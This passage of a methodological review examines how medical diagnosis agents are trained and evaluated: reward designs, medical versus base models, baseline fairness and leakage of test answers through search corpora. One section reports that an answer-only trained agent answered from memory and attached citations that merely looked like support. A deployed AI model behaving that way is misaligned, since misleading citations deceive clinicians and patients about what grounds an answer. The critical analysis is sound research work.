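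The same problem affects the ranking of rewards in the revised version. Zheng and colleagues removed the diagnosis reward last and concluded that the evidence rewards mattered most. The diagnosis reward may look weak partly because they tested its effect only after removing the other rewards. Three groups of rewards can be combined in eight ways, and they tested four.

The comparison between the full and target-only agents doesn't have this problem, because it directly compares two trained systems. It estimates how much the process rewards add when the agent has the whole corpus.

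### Rewarding information gain

Deep-DxSearch's matching reward gives no credit for retrieving a patient with a closely related disease. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "allergic sinusitis" and "allergic rhinitis", where evidence about one may help with the other even though the names differ.

An alternative is to reward information gain, meaning how much a retrieved text raises the probability of the correct diagnosis. A separate copy of a language model, with fixed weights, calculates the probability of each token in the correct answer with and without the new text. The gain is the difference between the two average log-probabilities. If a textbook passage raises the probability of each token in "Addison's disease" from 0.05 to 0.20, the gain is ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.39.

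The agent searches, writes notes on what it found, and repeats this up to three times. One reward covers the retrieved documents and another covers the notes. The document reward is given only when a later search adds more than the one before it so, oddly, an agent that finds the decisive passage on its first search gets no document reward. Miao and colleagues also withhold this reward if the first search doesn't help, so that the agent can't get it by searching badly on purpose and then improving.

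The agents trained on MedDDx-Plus, a set of symptom descriptions with known diagnoses, and were then tested on that source and three others they had not trained on. Each score below is the average of the exact-match rate and a measure that gives partial credit for closely related diseases. All the methods used the same base models and training protocol.

| Reward added to the reward for the answer | 3B model, familiar source | 3B model, all four sources | 7B model, familiar source | 7B model, all four sources |
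| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Search-R1) | 56.0 | 19.6 | 57.1 | 23.3 |
| Exact match in the notes | 50.1 | 20.6 | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Exact match in the notes and queries | 50.6 | 21.8 | 61.1 | 25.7 |
| Exact match in the notes and documents | 55.7 | 20.8 | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| Information gain from documents, scored by the agent itself | 53.2 | 22.2 | 54.5 | 24.1 |
| Information gain from documents and notes, scored by a fixed model (C-MIG) | 59.9 | 24.7 | 63.0 | 27.1 |

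C-MIG beat answer-only training by 5.1 points with the 3B model and 3.8 points with the 7B model. But on the familiar source, answer-only training beat every other process reward with the 3B model and two of the five process rewards with the 7B model. A process reward can help or hurt, depending on what it measures.

The gains on unfamiliar sources were also uneven. With the 7B model, C-MIG scored 15.7 on MedQA and answer-only training scored 15.9. The exact-match scores on MedQA are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, too few to detect a small difference. The main results have no confidence intervals, so a lead of a few points could be partly due to chance.

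Some of C-MIG's lead may come from its notes, which the Search-R1 agent doesn't write. To separate out the effect of the notes, Miao and colleagues started from the agent that already had a reward for them. With the 3B model, that agent scored 20.6. Adding an information-gain reward raised the score to 23.6 for documents alone, 23.1 for notes alone, and 24.7 for both. The two rewards overlap, since the document reward adds 3.0 points alone but only about 1.7 when the information-gain reward for notes is already in place.

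### More hits, but few more correct answers

Miao and colleagues also measured how often the retrieved documents contained the correct diagnosis, a measure similar to Hit@20. At the end of training with the 3B model, the answer-only agent had a hit rate of 40.3% and a diagnostic accuracy of 51.3%. Rewarding the agent for retrieving documents that named the correct diagnosis raised its hit rate to 51.5%, but its accuracy rose only to 51.8%. C-MIG had a slightly lower hit rate, 50.8%, but higher accuracy, 55.8%.

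Finding the right disease name 11 points more often therefore raised the agent's accuracy by only half a point. Deep-DxSearch also uses an exact-match reward for retrieval, so its large rise in Hit@20 may not explain its better diagnoses. But its matching tool returns a past patient's symptoms along with the diagnosis, which may be more useful than a document that only mentions the disease.

The answer-only agent also learned to search better in this study. Its hit rate and accuracy rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.988. Hit@20 stayed flat in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, but this result suggests that an answer-only reward can improve retrieval when training goes well. The correlation doesn't show that better retrieval caused the better answers, because many things improve together during training.

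Using a fixed model to score the evidence mattered more than using a medically adapted one. C-MIG's overall result fell from 24.7 with a fixed 3B scorer to 21.3 when the 3B agent scored its own evidence. Miao and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's changing weights, which can give the same document a different reward later in training. A fixed general 32B model raised the result only slightly, to 25.2, and a medically adapted model of that size gave almost the same result.

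### Does the agent use what it finds?

Rewarding an agent for finding evidence doesn't ensure that it will rely on that evidence. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied this in *MedAgent-R1* with an agent that answers medical exam questions and lists supporting claims, each with a citation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning under different rewards.

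The full reward gives credit for a correct answer only if a separate language model judges that every claim is supported by the passage it cites. It also adds a small bonus for retrieving passages relevant to the query and subtracts a small penalty for each search. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of exam questions and the share of claims that had no citation or no support in the cited passage.

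| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Answer-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Rewards for the answer and relevant searches, with a penalty for each search | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Full reward without the part for relevant searches | 73.4% | 6.5% |

Training that rewarded only the answer raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Adding rewards for the search changed little. Requiring support for claims nearly eliminated unsupported claims but barely changed accuracy.

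Chen and colleagues repeated their main runs with three seeds. Accuracy varied by about 0.4 points across seeds, so the full reward's lead of less than 0.6 points over the answer-only reward could easily be chance. The fall in unsupported claims is far too large to be chance. It is partly expected, because the reward targets the same property that the test measures. But a different language model graded the test, and physicians who checked its judgments largely agreed with them.

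Replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones lowered the full agent's accuracy by 17 points and the answer-only agent's by only 5. The answer-only agent had evidently been answering mostly from memory and adding citations that looked like support. This result is stronger evidence than the citation scores because the experiment tests whether the retrieved text affected the answer.

These were exam questions, many of which a model can answer from memory. Models did much worse from memory on Zheng and colleagues' cases, so an agent that ignored its evidence there would lose more accuracy. That may be one reason process rewards improved accuracy much more in their study. But Deep-DxSearch's reward doesn't measure whether the evidence supports the answer, so the improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the system's citations are reliable.

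The support requirement may also matter for safety. On 1,000 health consultations graded by GPT-5.5, answer-only training raised the safety score by 0.8 points over fine-tuning, a gain that could be due to chance. The model trained with the full reward scored 64.5, which was 13.2 points higher than with the answer-only reward.

In Chen and colleagues' system, the effect of each reward also depended on which others were used. Adding a reward for relevant searches and a penalty for each search to a system rewarded only for its answers raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Removing only the reward for relevant searches from the full system lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. This may be because an agent that must support its claims depends more on finding relevant passages.

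### Better searches or more searches?

A process reward can raise accuracy by teaching an agent to choose better queries or simply to search more. Zheng and colleagues' comparison can't separate these two effects, because the full agent took nearly twice as many actions as the target-only agent.

Miao and colleagues' design is closer to a fair test. Every agent had the same base model, training protocol and limit of three searches, and C-MIG still scored about 4 to 5 points higher overall than answer-only training. That advantage is much smaller than the one in Deep-DxSearch, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to attribute the difference to the search limit. The number of searches agents actually use may also still differ under the limit, because C-MIG's document reward requires at least two searches and so encourages its agents to search again when an answer-only agent might stop.

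A stricter comparison would require both agents to make one, two and then three searches, and compare their accuracy at each number. The agent trained with the process reward should be more accurate even with one search if that reward teaches better queries, but the answer-only agent should catch up when required to search more if the reward mainly teaches agents to keep searching.

Searching for longer could still help. In the revised study, physicians reviewed 108 rare-disease cases that Deep-DxSearch got wrong and identified stopping too early as a cause in about 31, even though its training had rewarded searching.

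## Are medically adapted models and specialised systems stronger baselines?

Most of the studies above compare versions of one model. Researchers who build a new diagnostic system usually also want to know whether it beats existing ones, so they compare it with medically adapted models and systems designed for diagnosis. These are stronger baselines than a general model only if medical training improved them. The most direct way to check is to compare each medical model with the general model it was adapted from.

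### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to seven medical language models, using exam-style questions. An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), covers ten models and adds questions about hospital notes. Both studies pair each medical model with a model of the same architecture and size that lacks only the extra medical training. One pair is Llama-2-70B and Meditron-70B, which Meditron's developers made by training Llama-2-70B further on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines.

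The researchers chose a prompt separately for each model. For most models, they tried 110 combinations of question format and worked examples on validation questions, then used the most accurate one on the test questions.

They then used a bootstrap to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. A program draws a new test of the same size from the original questions, allowing repeats, and subtracts the other model's accuracy from the medical model's. It does this 10,000 times. The medical model wins if the middle 95% of these differences is entirely above zero, loses if it is entirely below zero, and ties otherwise.

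| Questions and prompt | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam-style, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam-style, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The exam-style rows leave out three of the ten models, because their developers had already trained them on those question sets.

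The last row looks worst for medical training, but it covers only 30 comparisons, from ten pairs of models on three datasets. The medical models won eight, tied five and lost 17. In one dataset, models judge whether a statement follows from a passage in a patient's notes, and in the other two they identify what an abbreviation means, so none of the three tests diagnosis.

The medical models lost some comparisons because they failed to answer in the required form. Without worked examples, BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost to its base model on all eight clinical-note datasets, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the software allowed only the listed answers, BioMedGPT-LM-7B won on four of the eight. The same restriction reduced the medical models' losses in the last row of the table from 56.7% to 43.3% and raised their wins to 33.3%. The evidence that medical training made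 these models worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it rarely made them better.

Four of the clinical-note datasets are closer to diagnosis, because the model must decide whether a patient's notes show asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity. Two medical models, Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B, beat Llama-2-70B by around 20 points or more on these datasets. Jeong and colleagues warn that this may overstate the benefit of medical adaptation, because Llama-2-70B had no training in following instructions and may not answer reliably without examples. Part of Clinical-Camel's gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all.

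Medical training helped more consistently when the models were fine-tuned afterwards. After the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on exam-style questions, the medical model won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, though its average gain was only 1.6 points. After fine-tuning on clinical notes, however, 90.7% of comparisons were ties.

### How the prompt can decide the winner

The developer of a medical model may choose a prompt that suits it, then use the same prompt for the base model. To see how much this matters, Jeong and colleagues gave each medical model and its base model the medical model's best prompt and counted any higher score as a win. The medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam-style questions without worked examples, and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

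Changing only the prompt could reverse a result. When the prompt was chosen separately for each model and included three worked examples, Clinical-Camel won none of its exam-style comparisons and lost 36.4%. When both models used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one set of questions, apart from the examples, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

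LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images, also looks better if chance is ignored. It scored higher than its base model on five of eight datasets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

### Newer medical models

The ten language models are based on Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Mistral 7B, which are now old, so the results don't show how much medical training helps recent models such as MedGemma or Baichuan-M2. A more recent comparison by Ren and colleagues also gives reason for caution, because the small MedGemma did better than its base model on exams but worse on questions from hospital records.

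Deep-DxSearch offers some indirect evidence on whether a medical model is a better base for an agent. Zheng and colleagues built their main agent on Qwen2.5-14B, a general model, in the first version of the paper. In the revised version they used MedGemma-27B, a medically adapted model nearly twice the size. Averaged over the in-distribution test sets, with equal weight for each, top-1 accuracy rose from 41.4% to 42.2% on common diseases and from 50.2% to 52.5% on rare ones.

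This comparison is rough because the test cases may have changed between versions. Still, if medical adaptation gave a trained agent a large advantage, the difference would probably be larger, especially with the extra parameters. Training on thousands of cases may teach a general model much of what it lacks.

### Deep-DxSearch against whole systems

In the revised version, the MedGemma agent averaged 42.2% top-1 accuracy on common diseases across in-distribution sets, compared with 23.0% for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and 18.8% for GPT-4o. On rare diseases, the corresponding averages were 52.5%, 34.0% and 29.4%.

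Medical training didn't make Meditron-70B a stronger baseline. In Zheng and colleagues' study, it trailed the agent by more than 20 points on common diseases, which puts it below DeepSeek-R1, although they call it a strong baseline. In Jeong and colleagues' main tests without worked examples, it didn't significantly outperform Llama-2-70B on any dataset. Beating Meditron-70B is therefore weak evidence that an agent is better than a good general model.

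The other baselines include MedRAG, the retrieval toolkit from Xiong and colleagues' benchmark; CoD, a model fine-tuned to set out its diagnosis as a chain of reasoning; and MAC, in which several copies of a model act as doctors in a consultation. The table shows what each system shared with the MedGemma agent.

| System | Same corpus | Same training cases | Comparable base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
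| GPT-4o | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o with the agent's corpus | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | No | No |
| MedGemma | No | No | Yes, same family |
| Meditron-70B | No | No | No, built on Llama 2 |
| MedRAG | In part, general medical text | No | Unclear |
| CoD | No | No, fine-tuned on other data | No |
| MAC | No | No | Unclear |

MedRAG and MAC ran on GPT-4o in one comparison in the paper's first version, but Zheng and colleagues don't name the base model for either system in the main comparison. It is very unlikely to have been GPT-4o for every case, because both systems have scores on the Xinhua hospital's private records, and Zheng and colleagues didn't run GPT-4o on those.

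None of these systems had trained on the agent's cases, so the agent's lead over each of them includes whatever it gained from that training. Fine-tuning alone had raised MedGemma's accuracy on MIMIC-R by 26 points. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of a single component. MedGemma has a similar base model to the agent's but differs in both corpus and training, while GPT-4o with the agent's corpus still differs in model and training.

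That is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know why the agent works, but less of one for a hospital choosing a system. The hospital should compare each system at its best, even if they differ in every column. Training on past cases is then a fair advantage, as long as the hospital can train the agent on its own cases or training on other hospitals' cases also improves the agent's diagnoses there.

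The agent's lead was much smaller on out-of-distribution data, and these results are more relevant to a hospital that can't train the agent. On Mendeley, the agent scored 52.7% and the runner-up, MedRAG, scored 46.9%. On Xinhua-Rare, the agent scored 46.3% and MAC scored 45.1%. That 1.2-point gap is about ten of the 798 patients and could easily be due to chance. The choice of base model could also reverse the order, since the agent built on Baichuan-M2 scored only 39.3% on Xinhua-Rare.

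The agent had another advantage on Xinhua-Rare. According to the revised version's supplement, it could also search Xinhua records outside the test set during testing, though not during training. Subtracting the test cases from the hospital's validated total leaves 5,022 such records. The agent was therefore new to the hospital but could look up its past patients, and nothing in the descriptions of MAC or MedRAG suggests that they could do the same. The agent's result may not carry over to a hospital without a searchable archive.

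The comparison also never tests DeepSeek-R1 with the corpus, although it tests GPT-4o both with and without it. On common diseases, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.0% from memory and GPT-4o scored 24.0% with the corpus, so DeepSeek-R1 might have been a stronger rival if given the same search tools. The versions tested date from November 2024 for GPT-4o and May 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, so a hospital choosing a system now would need a new comparison with current models.

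According to the paper's abstract, the agent outperformed the second-best model by an average of 22.7%. If this means percentage points, it is hard to reconcile with the scores above, because DeepSeek-R1 alone was within 19.2 points of the agent on common diseases and 18.5 on rare ones.

In the first version, the specialised system CoD beat the agent on MedDialog, a set of online consultations, by 70.64% to 48.81%. CoD may have trained on similar consultations, which would have given it the kind of advantage the agent had on the other sets. Either way, a hospital offering online consultations would have learned more from this result than from the agent's average.

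### Two scores for one agent

The conflicting scores for the Qwen2.5-14B agent, mentioned earlier, also make the first version's ranking on unfamiliar cases uncertain.

| Collection | Score beside its untrained versions | Score beside other systems | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mendeley | 31.09% | 51.32% | 20.23 points |
| Xinhua-Rare | 35.13% | 45.16% | 10.03 points |

Zheng and colleagues say the two comparisons use the same data but don't explain why the scores differ. The higher scores make the agent competitive with the specialised systems. Using the lower scores in that comparison would place it fourth of eight on Mendeley and fifth of eight on Xinhua-Rare.

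The agent and the other systems may have been tested on different patients. The other systems' Mendeley scores are consistent with whole numbers of correct answers out of 216 cases, although the paper lists 757. The agent's score of 51.32% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of either total, so it may be an average of several runs or come from another set of cases.

Alternatively, the agent may have been able to search the extra Xinhua records in one comparison but not the other. That might explain the 10-point difference on Xinhua-Rare, but not the 20-point difference on Mendeley, for which the researchers describe no extra records. A copying error is also possible, though these differences are not exact round numbers, as the ones in the ablation are.

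The revised version's scores of 52.7% and 46.3% are close to the higher pair, but they come from an agent with a different base model, so they don't show which of the earlier scores is right. Until the researchers publish the answers for each case, the first version can't support a claim that its agent outperforms specialised systems on unfamiliar patients.

### Training the knowledge into the model

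Some developers try to avoid the need for retrieval by training the model on more medical knowledge. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this approach to rare diseases in *RareDxR1*. They argue that retrieval systems can miss the right document, and that reducing a patient's notes to a list of standard symptoms loses important detail. Their model reads the full notes and answers from what it learned in training.

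Jiang and colleagues first turned databases of rare diseases and PubMed articles into questions and answers. A question might ask which signs are typical of Addison's disease, for example. They also had larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning on training cases. When an attempt reached the wrong diagnosis, they returned it to the larger model with retrieved facts and other models' suggestions and asked it to find its mistake, whereas developers often discard such attempts.

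This produced 138,091 worked examples after the researchers removed reasoning that conflicted with known facts. They fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on these examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning, moving gradually from easier to harder cases and from listing possible diseases to naming one.

The table shows top-1 accuracy on RareArena, which supplied the training cases, and on rare-disease cases from MIMIC-IV that the researchers kept out of training.

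| Model | RareArena (1,025 cases) | MIMIC-IV (590 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| RareDxR1 built on Qwen3-14B | 55.5% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 25.8% | 39.8% |
| RareDxR1 built on DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 44.2% | 42.7% |
| Baichuan-M1-14B (medical) | 31.9% | 45.4% |

Comparing each trained model with its own base model gives good evidence that training can greatly improve diagnosis without retrieval. The gains were 23 and 27 points on the familiar source but only 8 to 9 on the unfamiliar one. Deep-DxSearch's gain from training fell similarly, so the weaker results at new hospitals are not limited to retrieval agents.

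Jiang and colleagues also argue that their model learned general diagnostic reasoning, because it did well on diseases with no training cases. For those diseases, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 15 of 52 patients, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-R1, a small difference in a small sample. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was 18 points on diseases with at least 19 training cases but only 2 points on those with fewer. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from training on many patients with the same disease. The model may also have learned about the diseases without training cases during the knowledge stage, which used databases that cover rare diseases in general.

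In their ablation, the DeepSeek-Distill base model included the correct disease in its first ten answers in 42.2% of cases. This rose to 52.1% after reinforcement learning alone, 62.2% after fine-tuning alone and 69.3% after both. Fine-tuning added more than reinforcement learning, whichever came first. Leaving out the examples in which failed attempts were corrected lowered the fine-tuned model's score by only 1.4 points.

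This specialised training didn't make RareDxR1 the best model on every kind of case. On a test of common diseases, the version built on DeepSeek-Distill scored 35.7%, eight points above its base model but ten below DeepSeek-R1. A study that used RareDxR1 as its only baseline for common diseases would therefore leave out a stronger general model that is available.

The study doesn't show that training knowledge into a model works better than retrieving it, because its baselines include no retrieval system. Its scores also can't be compared directly with Deep-DxSearch's. Both papers used RareArena, but Zheng and colleagues tested different cases from Jiang and colleagues and gave the models lists of symptoms instead of full notes. GPT-4o scored 41.7% in Jiang and colleagues' test and only 12.8% in Zheng and colleagues'. The better RareDxR1 model scored 55.5%, and the retrieval agent from Deep-DxSearch's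 first version scored 28.1%, so their leads over GPT-4o were similar, at about 14 and 15 points.

Jiang and colleagues got their best results with an optional last step in which RareDxR1 reads retrieved facts and other models' diagnoses, then revises its answer. This raised the Qwen3 version's score from 55.5% to 60.3% on RareArena and from 49.0% to 53.1% on MIMIC-IV. Some of that gain may come from the other models' diagnoses, but the result suggests that even a model trained extensively on rare diseases can benefit from information it doesn't hold in its weights.

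## Can the corpus give the answer away?

A corpus should help a model work out a diagnosis, but it may also contain the test patient's own diagnosis. A system that finds and copies it will do well on the test, but copying won't help with a new patient, whose diagnosis nobody has recorded yet. This is one form of leakage, which occurs when the answer to a test case reaches the model through its training data, the corpus or the case description.

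### Leakage and legitimate help

The table shows four routes, with the woman who has Addison's disease as the test case.

| Route | How it could happen | What would prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same patient | The corpus includes another of her hospital stays, with the diagnosis | Keep all of a patient's records on one side of the split |
| Source article | Her case comes from a published report, and the corpus includes that report | Remove the report from the corpus |
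| Near-duplicate | Two datasets took her case from the same report and worded it differently | Match the original identifiers, then compare the texts |
| Case description | Her description mentions "known adrenal insufficiency" | Check the descriptions and remove such phrases |

A record of a different patient with Addison's disease is legitimate help, even if the two patients' symptoms were very similar. A doctor could have found that record on the day the woman came in, so finding it is part of the skill the test should measure.

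Some cases are less clear. Suppose an article describes two sisters with the disease, and one is a test case while the other is in the corpus. They are different patients, but the article appeared only after doctors had diagnosed both, so it could not have helped those doctors. The record of the woman's own earlier hospital stay would be available to her doctor, but if it already names Addison's disease, an agent can copy the diagnosis from it without working it out.

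A copy of the case in the corpus can distort a comparison more than a hint in the case description, because only systems that search can use the copy. A hint can also help a model that answers from memory.

Leakage, where the corpus contains copies of test cases, can inflate the measured gain from retrieval much more than the measured gain from training. In an invented example, a model scores 15% from memory and 20% when prompted to use retrieval, and a trained agent scores 45%. Suppose a tenth of the test cases then have a copy in the corpus. The prompted model finds half of the copies, the trained agent finds nine-tenths, and both answer correctly whenever they find one. Their scores rise to about 24% and 50%. The apparent gain from adding retrieval nearly doubles, from 5 percentage points to 9, while the gain from training rises only from 25 to 26.

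### Two corpora that suited the test too well

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, tested models on descriptions of 121 rare diseases from China's national catalogue. ChatGPT-4o included the right disease, as the main diagnosis or one of five alternatives, 90.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so 47.9% of the time. When the researchers gave Qwen a knowledge base to search, its score rose to 79.3%.

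The knowledge base consisted of ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions. For each description, the software fetched the closest entry, and Qwen's main diagnosis matched the one in that entry 85.9% of the time. Copying 85.9% of the answers from a source that is right 90.1% of the time would alone give about 77% accuracy, close to Qwen's actual score.

Zhong and colleagues left ChatGPT-4o's mistakes in the knowledge base because they mainly wanted to know how precisely the system retrieved and followed the entries. The experiment is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't show that retrieval would help with a case that a stronger model hasn't already answered.

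A corpus can also suit a test too well without containing any of its answers. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) added retrieval to Gemini 2.5 Flash and raised its accuracy on 488 medical exam questions from 52.15% to 65.57%. They warn that because they built the benchmark, they knew what kinds of questions it contained and could add texts tailored to them, so they don't treat the gain as evidence that retrieval improves medical understanding. A fairer test would have someone who hasn't seen the questions choose the corpus.

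### Where Deep-DxSearch could leak

In the paper's revised version, Deep-DxSearch's corpus holds 155,442 patient records and 23.9 million PubMed articles. Many of the records come from the same sources as the test cases. According to the first version's supplement, 61,471 MIMIC-IV cases passed the quality filters. Zheng and colleagues used 9,441 of them for training and testing and put the other 52,030 in the searchable database. They split PMC-Patients the same way, with 6,421 cases for training and testing and 49,633 for the database.

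This keeps a case from appearing on both sides within one source. But the researchers describe dividing the data by case and don't mention keeping all cases from the same patient or article on one side. A patient with a chronic disease may have several hospital stays in MIMIC-IV. If the assignment were random, another stay that passed the filters would have about an 85% chance of being in the database. Published case reports raise a similar problem, because one article can describe several patients.

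RareArena's cases also come from PMC-Patients, which adds a further risk that the same patient is both a test case and a searchable record. The database includes 49,633 of the roughly 167,000 PMC-Patients summaries. If these were chosen at random, they would include about 30% of RareArena's test patients. The true share may be much lower, because Zheng and colleagues used PMC-Patients for common diseases and RareArena for rare ones. They don't describe removing any overlap, though they could do so simply by matching the original identifiers.

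The results suggest that few RareArena cases have an exact copy in the corpus. The matching tool would give an exact copy the highest possible similarity score, even if the agent entered only some of the patient's symptoms, so if copies were common, an untrained model should often find one. In the first version, Qwen2.5-14B with prompted retrieval listed the correct disease among its first five answers in only 15.5% of RareArena cases, compared with 13.2% when it answered from memory.

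The PubMed articles could also give the answer away. Case report abstracts often include the diagnosis, so an agent that searches for a test patient's symptoms could find the report about that patient. Zheng and colleagues don't describe removing these source articles either.

Some evidence suggests that this route added little. In the first version's ablation, removing PubMed, Wikipedia and the textbooks together raised accuracy by 3.79 points on common diseases and 2.72 on rare ones. The agent in that test already lacked its process rewards and the model that summarises long documents, so the full agent might have been better at finding and using a source article.

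Zheng and colleagues filtered the case descriptions more carefully, excluding cases that disclosed the diagnosis and removing symptoms that merely restated the disease's name or a synonym. Even so, three of 25 MIMIC-R cases failed the "no leakage" criterion in a manual check reported in the revised version. With so few cases checked, the true share of failures could be between about 3% and 31%. In the first version, Qwen2.5-14B diagnosed only 7.9% of MIMIC-R cases from memory, so few descriptions can have named the disease outright, but subtler hints may remain.

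Another filter used the answer to choose the cases, keeping only those whose symptoms were representative and distinctive of the recorded disease. This excluded patients with unusual symptoms, who are often the hardest to diagnose, and made the remaining patients with each disease more alike. Searching for similar patients therefore probably works better in this test than it would in a hospital.

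### How much the patient records contribute

In the revised version's ablation, removing patient records lowered accuracy more than removing any other part of the corpus, by 5.5 points on common diseases and 4.1 on rare ones. These drops suggest that copies among the records added only a few points on average, unless the agent could find the same answers elsewhere in the corpus.

The first version gave much larger drops of 11.78 and 17.46 points, and a supplementary table in the revision still shows the 17.46. That ablation ends with the untrained model, so the larger drops also include the effect of removing the rest of the agent's training.

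Zheng and colleagues also tried adding invented patients for diseases missing from the database. They drew typical symptoms from the disease profiles, varied them, and had GPT-4o and human reviewers check the results. The invented patients didn't measurably improve diagnosis, so the researchers left them out. This may be because the agent could already look up the profiles. Real records may also help because they show how patients differ from the textbook, or because some are unusually similar to the test cases.

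### What the de-duplication table shows

The revised version addresses the concern about copies with a de-duplication table. Zheng and colleagues used embeddings to compare cases, removed near-duplicates above a chosen similarity threshold, and reported the agent's accuracy again. At a threshold of 0.90, most scores changed little. The main exception was RareBench, where accuracy fell from 71.44% to 64.31% with one of the embedding models.

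This is good evidence that near-identical records don't explain most of the agent's success. Even the lower RareBench score is far above the 34.7% that Qwen2.5-14B reached with prompted retrieval in the first version, although the base models differ.

The fall on RareBench is still large compared with the total contribution of the patient records. RareBench is one of three rare-disease test sets, so a 7.1-point fall there would lower their equally weighted average by 2.4 points. That is more than half of the 4.1 points lost by removing every patient record. The comparison is rough because the two results come from separate experiments and RareBench is a small test set.

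Even before any training, prompted retrieval raised Qwen2.5-14B's top-5 accuracy on RareBench from 31.4% to 59.2%, a far larger gain than on any other set. This may be because the database contained near-copies of the test patients, or because it contained many different patients with the same diseases, which would be legitimate help.

A similarity filter can't distinguish these explanations. It will catch a case copied with small changes in wording. But two unrelated patients with the same disease may also have nearly identical symptom lists, especially short ones, and removing one of their cases from the corpus deprives the agent of legitimate help.

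The filter can also miss a second record from the same patient. Suppose the woman first came to hospital with tiredness and low mood, then returned with vomiting and very low blood pressure. Her two records may score well below 0.90, although both end in a diagnosis of Addison's disease. A filter that compares only patient records also leaves any published report of her case in the PubMed collection.

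The strictness of a 0.90 similarity threshold also depends on the embedding model, because one model may give most pairs of patients a similarity above 0.80 while another spreads the scores more widely.

A further experiment could help explain the RareBench result. Researchers could keep the near-duplicates and, for each one, remove a less similar record of a patient with the same disease. If accuracy falls as much as it does without the near-duplicates, the agent was probably benefiting from having more examples of the disease. If it falls much less, the near-duplicates were helping in some additional way, and identifiers could show whether they came from the same patients or articles as the test cases.

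Researchers should also remove copies of test cases before training. A model fine-tuned on a copy may remember the answer even after that copy is deleted from the corpus.

### Building a cleaner test

Every system that searches should use the same frozen corpus, with nothing added for a particular system or test set. Zheng and colleagues did this for prompted retrieval and their trained agent, but not for most of the rival systems. A shared corpus makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove leakage. A model answering from memory still can't use the copies of test cases in the corpus, and some agents will find more of them than others.

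Researchers should group records by patient and source article before dividing them into training and test sets. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* (Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan, 2026) grouped its cases by article. The dataset has 69,146 cases from published reports and covers 1,727 rare diseases. All the cases from one article went into the same set, so no test patient shared an article with a training patient.

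The corpus should also date from before the test cases, as it would in a hospital. This excludes published reports about the test patients and later summaries that discuss them. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology test came close to this design, because its questions were based on case reports newer than those the system could search.

Whether a model could have seen the information in a dataset depends on when that information first appeared, which may be long before the dataset's release. Zheng and colleagues chose the Mendeley collection partly because it was released in June 2025, too late for the tested models to have seen it. But the collection compiles links between 85 diseases and 172 symptoms from existing literature and databases. The models may have learned the same links from those sources, and Deep-DxSearch's disease profiles may contain them too. Using these links is legitimate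 because they are ordinary medical knowledge.

### What a simple search can achieve

A retrieval-only baseline would show how much of a score search can achieve without a language model. A program would enter all the patient's symptoms into the matching tool and copy the diagnosis of the most similar past patient. To produce a ranked list, it could take the 20 most similar patients and add up their similarity scores for each disease. If two patients with Addison's disease score 0.82 and 0.77 and one with depression scores 0.80, Addison's disease gets 1.59 and ranks above depression.

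Suppose this program scores 60% on a test set and the agent scores 64%. The database and similarity formula would then be enough to achieve most of the agent's score, and the agent's reasoning would add little. Running the program again after de-duplication would also help detect leakage, because a large drop in its score would show how much it had relied on near-copies.

In the first version of the Deep-DxSearch paper, the baseline closest to copying diagnoses from similar past patients is MedCPT, a 109-million-parameter model that scores how well each possible diagnosis fits the case description. It had a top-1 accuracy of 27.6% on Xinhua-Rare, the same as Qwen2.5-14B with prompted retrieval, but only 3.2% on Mendeley. MedCPT doesn't search past patients, so its results can't show how accurate that copying would be.

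In ZebraMap, Islam and colleagues tested a fuller set of simple baselines on 10,895 cases. They used a large language model only to write explanations, after the ranking was final.

| Method | How it ranks diseases | Correct disease first | Correct disease in first ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | Shared words between the case and disease profiles | 15.0% | 34.4% |
| MedCPT embeddings | Similar meaning between the case and disease profiles | 18.8% | 47.6% |
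| Reranking | A second MedCPT model re-scores the leading candidates | 20.7% | 48.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Words and word pairs learned from 47,930 past cases | 31.0% | 62.8% |
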